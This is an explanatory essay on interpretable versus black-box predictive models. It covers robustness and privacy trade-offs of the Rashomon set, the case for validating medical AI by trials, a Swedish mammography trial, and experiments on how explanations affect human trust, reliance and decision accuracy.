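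A short model can also be easy to fool with a small change to its input. The Florida rule list predicts an arrest for a 30-year-old with four prior offences, but changing the four to a three makes it predict no arrest. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that short rule lists are generally vulnerable to such changes. If each condition tests a single yes-or-no feature, changing one feature per case is enough to cause many errors, unless one of the two outcomes is rare. Small changes can fool neural networks too, so this result doesn't favour black boxes, but it is evidence against the idea that simplicity makes a model robust.

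### Spare models and leaked data

Hsu and colleagues suggest relying on the Rashomon set, the collection of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If someone finds a way to fool the model in use, the organisation can switch to another model in the set without training a new one.

The replacement has to be different enough. Let $\hat{f}$ be the model under attack and $f$ the replacement. On the altered cases,

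$$|\text{error}(f) - \text{error}(\hat{f})| \le \text{share of cases on which } f \text{ and } \hat{f} \text{ disagree}$$

Suppose $\hat{f}$ gets 40% of the altered cases wrong. A replacement that disagrees with it on 5% of them must get at least 35% wrong. One that disagrees on 30% could get as few as 10% wrong, though it could also be worse than the original.

In experiments with small decision trees, trees whose predictions differed more from the best tree's tended to do better on cases designed to fool the best tree. An organisation under attack could therefore switch to a different model, but it has to notice the attack first. An attacker who knows several of the models can also try to fool them all at once, though Hsu and colleagues think this would take a lot of resources and sometimes be impossible.

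They also prove that the set survives small changes in the population. If a model's error is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best possible before the change, it stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best afterwards, provided that

$$\mathrm{KL}(D \,\|\, D') \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{8}$$

Here $D$ and $D'$ are the old and new populations, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If $\varepsilon$ is two percentage points, the limit is 0.00005. If half of a lender's applicants have a short credit history, and nothing else about the applicants changes, the guarantee holds only until their share rises to about 50.5%. The theorem doesn't cover larger changes, though models may well tolerate them.

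The theorem also doesn't guarantee that predictions stay accurate, because even the best model may get worse. It assumes that people with the same features keep the same risk. A hospital that stopped sending asthmatics to intensive care would break that assumption, so the theorem does not cover the case that made the pneumonia model dangerous. It also applies to any type of model, readable or not.

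An organisation that publishes many good models risks exposing private information in its training data. A single small tree reveals little, because the information it can carry grows roughly in proportion to its number of leaves, but each additional tree gives an attacker more information about the same records. Hsu and colleagues trained trees on samples of 100 cases and gave up to 200 of the trees, a few at a time, to a program that tries to reconstruct the data. Its reconstructions were more accurate when the trees differed more from one another, so the diversity that makes a good replacement model available also helps an attacker.

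A hundred cases is a very small data set, and a bank's records would be harder to reconstruct. Freiesleben and colleagues wanted rejected applicants to know whether equally good models disagree about them. A bank could tell applicants how many of its models would have approved them and still keep its spare models private.

### The argument from validation

Some philosophers and medical ethicists think that the demand for understanding is a mistake, at least in medicine. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

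1. An expert's explanation is a good reason for trust when the field knows its causes well. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they can calculate the loads.
2. Medicine seldom has such knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain.
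3. Convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false.
4. A careful trial can show that a treatment works even if nobody can say why. The same is true of a predictive model.
5. If a black box is more accurate, choosing a readable model instead means missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. Some of these ethicists call a general preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice".

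They conclude that hospitals should treat a model like a drug. Regulators would approve it for a specific use once it had been tested for that use, and researchers would keep checking it afterwards. Durán (2025) develops a general theory along these lines, computational reliabilism, which holds that people have good reason to accept an output if a reliable algorithm produced it. Durán counts formal checks, performance measures, expert skill and the practices of a research field as signs of reliability, none of which requires anyone to follow the algorithm's steps.

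*Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises the philosopher Maya Krishnan's case against the idea of interpretability. She argues that the word has no clear meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that an account of what caused an output doesn't justify it, just as a description of a person's neurons firing doesn't give her reasons for an answer. She adds that people want interpretability in order to achieve other goals, such as fairness and reliability, and that they should pursue those goals by whatever means work best.

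The objection about neurons applies much more to a neural network's internal activity than to a scorecard. "Two points for late payments" describes how the model reached its total, but is also a reason a loan officer can assess. Krishnan's point about goals is harder to answer. If the aim is reliability, a hospital should compare reading a model with other ways of making it reliable.

Defenders of validation argue that the pneumonia model correctly predicted who dies under the usual care, and that the mistake was using it to predict who would die without that care. Asthma was only the most visible sign of this mistake, because every patient's outcome depends partly on treatment. Even after an expert redraws the asthma term, the other 55 terms still describe patients under the usual care. In their view, the researchers needed to think harder about what their data could show. With better records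 of treatment, even a simple model could have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

This is largely right, and it means the edited model wasn't safe either. But the researchers discovered their mistake by reading a rule. They could have worked it out beforehand from how hospitals treat patients, but they hadn't. Readable models can draw attention to questions people should have asked about the data.

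### A trial of 106,000 women

The argument from validation is strongest when a large randomised trial supports it. Gommers and colleagues published the full results of one in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial covered about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. For the other half, an AI system first scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists would read it.

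With AI, radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, without raising more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the interim results, radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do.

Nobody needed to follow the AI's calculations to learn this. The evidence is also better than any available for the interpretable models described so far. The only evidence for the seizure score 2HELPS2B comes from comparing hospitals before and after they introduced it, and the repaired pneumonia model has no results from patients.

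However, the trial did not compare a black box with a readable model, so it doesn't show that the benefit required an opaque one. It also tested radiologists working with an AI, not an AI alone. A radiologist looked at every mammogram and could disregard the AI's marks. In a review of the debate, Blackman similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

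Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, turn the charge of lethal prejudice against those who put accuracy before interpretability. A model helps patients only through what doctors and patients do with its output, so an accurate model that they misread or ignore may do less good than a less accurate one that they understand. That is possible, but a trial like the Swedish one measures what happens when doctors use the model, so any serious misreading of the AI would have shown up in the detection rate.

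### What a trial can miss

A trial's average results can hide harm to a small group. Suppose the 1990s project had tested its neural network on 10,000 patients, with the network guiding admissions for half of them. If each half included 250 patients with asthma, and the network sent them home, raising their risk of death from 4% to 12%, it would have caused 20 extra deaths. But each half would have had about 540 deaths in total, and chance alone would typically have made the two totals differ by about 30. The harm could easily have gone unnoticed, and if the network had helped other patients, it might even have looked like a success.

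An analysis of asthmatics alone would show 30 deaths against 10, a difference that is hard to overlook. But the researchers would have to think of analyzing asthmatics separately, and by then 20 more people would have died. Reading the rule revealed the same danger in advance, at no risk to anyone. Yoon (2021) argues for giving interpretability priority alongside empirical testing. This example suggests one way to combine them, which is to have people read the model and list the groups that worry them, then report the trial results for each group.

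The other common reply to the argument from validation is that a trial covers only the conditions in which it took place. The Swedish trial, which used one AI system in one country's screening programme, can't show how well the system would work with different mammography machines, in a population with different rates of cancer, or after the manufacturer updates the software. Drugs have a similar problem when doctors give them to patients unlike those in the trials, but the drug itself doesn't change.

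Defenders of validation answer that hospitals should keep monitoring a model after they adopt it. This works well when outcomes are common and appear quickly, but cancers missed at screening are rare and slow to appear. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women a year and normally sees 16 cancers between screenings. If its AI gets worse and the number rises to 20, the clinic can't tell this from an ordinary bad year, since chance alone moves the number by about four. To detect the change, the clinic would need several years of data, or data from many clinics.

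Staff can get a faster warning by monitoring the model's inputs and outputs. If the share of mammograms with a high score doubles in the month after a clinic installs a new machine, something has probably changed. This monitoring works for black boxes too, but it doesn't show whether the predictions have become worse. With a readable model, staff could also see which features caused the change and judge whether it makes medical sense.

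Some errors never appear in the recorded outcomes. A lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so if its model wrongly turns away people with a short credit history, the mistake won't show up as unexpected defaults. The lender could approve a few such applicants at random and see whether they repay, which costs money but works for any model. Otherwise, someone has to read the model and judge whether a short history should count for so many points.

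## Do people trust interpretable models more, and decide better with them?

Developers and experts may look for faults in a model only once, before anyone uses it, but a loan officer or doctor who uses it has to decide in each case whether to follow it. Supporters of interpretable models hope that people who can see how a model works will trust it more and also notice when it is wrong. These hopes can conflict, because people who trust a model more may check it less.

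### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is behaviour, acting on a model's advice. A clerk may rely on a model she distrusts because her manager insists. Trustworthiness is how dependably the system does its job. People can trust a system more or less than its dependability warrants.

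More trust isn't always better. Suppose a model advises three loan officers on the same 100 applications and gives the right advice on 80 of them. Each officer can only approve or refuse, so overriding wrong advice always leads to the right decision. (The numbers are invented.)

| Officer | Right advice followed | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
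|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Ben | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Cara | 74 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 88 |

Ben and Cara each follow the model 80 times, so counting how often they agree with it shows no difference between them. But Ben overrides it at random and makes fewer correct decisions than the model would alone, while Cara overrides it mostly when it is wrong and makes more. If a persuasive explanation led both to follow every recommendation, as Ann does, Ben would make 12 more correct decisions and Cara would make eight fewer.

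Cara comes closest to appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure this and found that researchers haven't settled on a method. Ten of the studies counted how often people followed wrong advice or rejected right advice, as the table does. The drawback of this method is that a person who agrees with the model might have made the same decision without it.

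Another ten studies used measures that compare each person's decision before and after seeing the advice:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong decisions corrected after right advice}}{\text{wrong first decisions that met right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right decisions kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{right first decisions that met wrong advice}}$$

Suppose Cara is initially wrong on 25 applications where the model is right, and corrects 19 of those decisions. Her relative AI reliance is 76%. She is initially right on 16 applications where the model is wrong, and keeps 14 of those decisions, so her relative self-reliance is 88%. These figures imply that she would have made only 71 correct decisions on her own. She and the model do better together than either alone, which is the usual reason for keeping a person involved.

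Most of the 22 studies also asked people to rate their feelings about the system, such as trust or confidence. Raees and Papangelis warn that these ratings don't show whether people relied on the advice at the right times.

### Do people trust explainable systems more?

People trust interpretable models more, but only slightly. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. They call this moderate in the abstract, but on the scale they use in the paper, a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3 is weak. Differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20 squared).

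The correlation doesn't show that explanations cause trust. People who already trust a system may rate its explanations more generously, and a careful company may both build a better system and explain it better. Other factors can also matter more than explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a website that estimated their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculation made little difference to them. They trusted the website mainly because it was built by researchers rather than a for-profit company.

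The correlation also doesn't show whether the trust was deserved. Good explanations should raise trust in reliable systems and lower it in unreliable ones, so if the studies included both, a weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean the explanations failed. Atf and Lewis conclude that designers should concentrate on making systems trustworthy, which they can control, even if people don't trust them at once.

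Atf and Lewis report a single correlation for all 90 studies, only 25 of which used interpretable models. The correlation is therefore little help in judging whether people trust a scorecard more than a black box with explanations.

### Pricing apartments with clear and opaque models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States. Participants estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, with help from a linear model. For some, the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight. Half of each group saw the model's weights, and the other half saw only a box labelled "model". Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment.

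The researchers chose the models and apartments so that, with one exception, the two models predicted the same price. Differences in behaviour therefore had to come from how the model looked. This is a cleaner comparison than one between a real scorecard and a real neural network, which would also differ in accuracy.

**The first experiment** had 1,250 participants, a fifth of whom had no model. Participants practised on ten apartments, then priced twelve more. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own price. The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they predicted a price of $1.5 million. The researchers invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but they were confident that $1.5 million was far too high.

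People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. Their average error was $129,000 smaller than that of the worst group, which saw all eight weights. A model can therefore be hard to simulate even when all its weights are visible.

Being able to simulate the model didn't lead people to follow it more closely. On the ten ordinary apartments, participants with the clear two-feature model stayed no closer to its prices than participants with the opaque eight-feature model did to theirs. They reported slightly more confidence in their model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this didn't affect their behaviour. All the groups with a model priced these apartments more accurately than the group without one, but less accurately than if they had always accepted the model's price.

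People should have moved away from the model's price for the apartment with three bathrooms, but those who could see the weights did so less than those who couldn't. The group with the clear two-feature model gave an average price of $1.48 million, almost exactly the model's figure. The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the weights priced it less accurately than those who didn't, and people with no model priced it most accurately.

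The researchers had reasonably expected the opposite, since the model's weights were on the screen. Anyone looking at them could work out that three bathrooms added $1.05 million to the price of a small apartment, but people still missed the error.

**The second experiment** tested whether New York's high prices had confused people. The researchers divided the prices by ten and recruited 750 new participants. The main results were the same, but the small difference in confidence disappeared.

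**The third experiment** changed the order of events. Its 1,000 participants priced all twelve apartments before they met the model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their prices. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final price} - \text{first price}|}{|\text{model's price} - \text{first price}|}$$

If someone first says $1 million, the model then says $1.4 million and she settles on $1.2 million, the weight is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. A weight of 1 would mean she adopted the model's price. Again, people gave the clear two-feature model no more weight than the opaque eight-feature one. Another group saw the opaque model's predictions labeled "Human Expert" and followed them no more closely.

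This time, people who saw the weights did not do worse on the unusual apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons. People who had already priced each apartment had probably looked at it more carefully, so the weights were less likely to distract them from its odd layout. In the earlier experiments, participants had also set their final price with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could simulate the model had guessed high, while those who couldn't had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed it would allow for the strange layout.

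The fourth experiment tested these ideas on 800 people, using only the two-feature model and no guessing step. For the unusual apartments, the researchers showed half of the participants a red warning to consider the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again did worse, so their guesses can't have been the whole cause. With the warning, people moved further from the model's inflated price, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. This supports the idea that the weights had distracted people from the apartment.

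The experiments were large, and the researchers published their hypotheses in advance, but the participants were lay people earning a few dollars for a short task. An estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in 726 square feet with or without a warning, and a loan officer who uses the same scorecard for a year would stop being distracted by it. The display of eight weights may also have confused people because this particular model subtracted money for each extra room. This made statistical sense, since the number of rooms is related to the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, but it could easily have looked like a mistake.

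Researchers often test interpretability by asking whether people can predict a model's output, and assume that people who can will also use the model better. These experiments still cast doubt on that assumption, because people's ability to predict the output improved a great deal but the quality of their decisions did not.

### What explanations add to advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. In each experiment, people made decisions that were either right or wrong. Haag measured each effect in standard deviations, dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores within a group.

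| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in experiments with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with AI predictions and explanations would outscore someone without help about 64% of the time. They would outscore someone with AI predictions but no explanations about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected if explanations made no difference. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the predictions rather than the explanations.

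Even 0.09 is probably too high. The average benefit was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias. In those with a low risk, it was 0.05, which is compatible with no benefit. Typical weaknesses were that researchers did not report how they had assigned people to groups, or that they excluded many participants afterwards.

Haag's results give only limited support to the idea that a small average hides large gains in some experiments and large losses in others. Without the five most unusual results, the average was 0.10 and the others varied little more than chance would predict, though removing extreme results is bound to make the rest look more alike. The effects of different kinds of explanation did not differ significantly: 0.11 for lists of important features, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

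Haag's analysis covers only accuracy, so explanations might still save time or help people learn. It also leaves out tasks in which people estimate a number, such as the price of an apartment. The apartment experiments are therefore separate evidence for the same conclusion.

One possible reason for such small effects is that an explanation can both help and harm the same person. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether cars cost more or less than $15,000. All received advice from a model, and about half also saw which features had influenced that advice, according to SHAP. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make it commit clear mistakes.

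People who saw explanations found the system more transparent. Those who found it more transparent were less likely to give up a correct answer for wrong advice, other things being equal. But they also thought the system was more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and people with these beliefs gave up correct answers more often. Explanations may therefore help people find errors but also lead them to think they don't need to look.

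This account is plausible, but the experiment supports only part of it. Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random but measured beliefs only after the task, with a questionnaire. A participant who had just followed the system twelve times might have called it competent to justify doing so.

### Clinicians and data scientists

Experts might use explanations better than people recruited online. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some patients, they also saw a model's predictions. *The Hospitalist* reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations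 with the predictions and 231 saw only the predictions.

With an ordinary model and explanations, the clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their accuracy without AI. With a systematically biased model, it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations based on the patients' images didn't prevent this, according to Jabbour and colleagues. These were written cases, not real patients, so the clinicians couldn't order another test or ask a colleague. But the study tested explanations in the situation where they matter most, when the model is faulty and the person using it knows the subject.

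In a smaller experiment, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that the gain from adding the map wasn't statistically significant. Every surgeon completed the three stages in the same order, so part of that small gain may have come from looking at the scans again.

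Some favourable results come from studies that couldn't have detected over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, as the paper acknowledges, so anyone who always followed the advice would have got a perfect score.

Data scientists are a different kind of expert, since they know the methods better than the subject. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 of them examine a model that predicted which Americans earned over $50,000. Six worked with an additive model and its curves, and five with boosted trees and SHAP. The researchers had planted several common problems in the data and asked questions that gave participants a chance to notice them. They also asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work.

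| Problem | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| Some high earners' ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Two features that both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994, which might not fit the present | 10 of 11 |

The false ages produced a spike in the predictions at 38, and most participants either missed it or didn't recognise what it meant. Almost everyone saw the problem with the old data, but they didn't need a chart to see it. Because the table combines the results for both tools, it doesn't show whether the additive model's curves were more useful than SHAP.

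Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, even after a standard tutorial. Many leaned towards putting the model into use even when they had noticed something suspicious or the researchers had shown them nonsensical charts. More experienced participants were less inclined to do this. Participants trusted the tools partly because the tools were publicly available and produced charts at all. People therefore need practice to read an additive model, and a developer can't assume that anyone has understood the curves kept on file.

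### How much of this concerns interpretable models?

Little of the evidence comes from tests of interpretable models. Most of the experiments in Haag's analysis used post-hoc methods, and Haag leaves a comparison with interpretable models to future research. The studies of clinicians, neurosurgeons and car prices also used post-hoc explanations. The apartment experiments are the main direct test of an interpretable model, though about half of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study also used one. None of these studies compared the decisions of professionals using an interpretable model in their real work with those of colleagues using an equally accurate black box. The hospital studies of the seizure score 2HELPS2B are closer to real work, but they didn't include a black box for comparison.

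Participants in the apartment experiments overlooked the model's error even though they saw its actual weights. This weakens a fair objection from supporters of interpretable models, who can argue that post-hoc explanations may fail because they are wrong about the model, a defect that a scorecard doesn't have. A faithful explanation makes it possible to find a mistake, but someone still has to notice that the case is unusual and connect it with the right line of the model.

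A small pilot study for the third apartment experiment suggests that people can learn a clear model's weights by working with it. Participants who had used the two-feature model began to price new apartments much as it did, even before they saw its predictions. This would usually help them, because the model was more accurate than they were. Users of a black box can't learn its weights this way, or at least not as quickly. But people who learn a model's rules may also learn its faults, and an officer who has come to believe that every bathroom adds $350,000 can no longer check the model independently.

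Another limitation is that the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and seven studies used simulated AI instead of a working system. People with nothing at stake may not bother to read an explanation that a doctor would study carefully. But the choice of participants may not fully account for the results, since clinicians' knowledge didn't protect them from the biased model.

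### Making people think before they agree

Designers can change when people see a model's advice, rather than what they see of the model. The most common approach is to make people decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compares this with showing the advice immediately. Immediate advice is quicker and takes less mental effort, but people may start from it and adjust too little. Deciding first is meant to make them think about the case.

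In the third apartment experiment, people decided first and the clear model did no harm. This fits the theory but doesn't properly test it, because the experiment also had a shorter practice phase and no guessing step, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to decide first or second. Cau and Spano also cite several studies whose results suggest that people who decide first may do better only because they agree with the AI more often, including when it is wrong.

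Deciding before seeing the model's advice can take much longer. Suppose a loan officer needs ten minutes to assess an application alone and four minutes when she starts from the advice. With 30 applications a day, deciding first would take her five hours instead of two, plus the time to read the advice. A bank might accept this for large loans but not for small ones, and in an emergency department it may be impossible.

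Other remedies have a mixed record. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, second opinions, explanations in the form of logical rules, and various ways of forcing people to think helped. Lists of important features, similar past cases and displays of the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect. Giving people a poor impression of the system made their reliance worse. That makes sense, because someone who becomes generally suspicious, like the loan officer Ben, overrides good advice as well as bad. Each finding comes from only a few studies, so they are better used as ideas to test than as rules for design.

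People are also more willing to check advice when a mistake would have consequences for them and checking is easy. An explanation that takes longer to read than the case itself will probably go unread, which is a reason to keep models short. For the same reason, a hospital can't fix over-reliance by changing how advice is displayed if its doctors have 30 seconds per patient.

Showing a model's confidence is easy, but it can mislead people. Cau and Spano had 288 people decide on eight loan applications. When the model was highly confident, people followed it more and found the task less demanding. This is useful only if the model is usually right when it is confident. Lists of important features didn't make people's decisions more accurate. Counterfactuals did, mostly because people accepted more of the correct predictions, although they found counterfactuals harder to understand. This is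 only one experiment, and it conflicts with Haag's average for counterfactuals, but it is another reason not to choose an explanation by asking people which they find clearest.

The warning in the fourth apartment experiment worked better than any display of the model. It pointed out what was unusual about the apartment, and because it relied only on the apartment's features, it also helped people who were using the opaque model. The researchers knew in advance which apartments were unusual, but a bank would need software to find unusual applications. If that software flagged 100 applications and the model was wrong about only five of them, loan officers would soon learn to ignore the warning. If it flagged too few, they might assume that advice without a warning was safe.

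A lender or hospital can test these remedies on its own staff, using past cases with known outcomes. It could randomly assign staff to see the model's advice immediately or after making an initial decision, with or without the model's workings. It could then calculate how often they corrected their own mistakes and how often they rejected the model's wrong advice. Some of the advice has to be wrong, because otherwise the remedy that makes people follow the model most often will score best.
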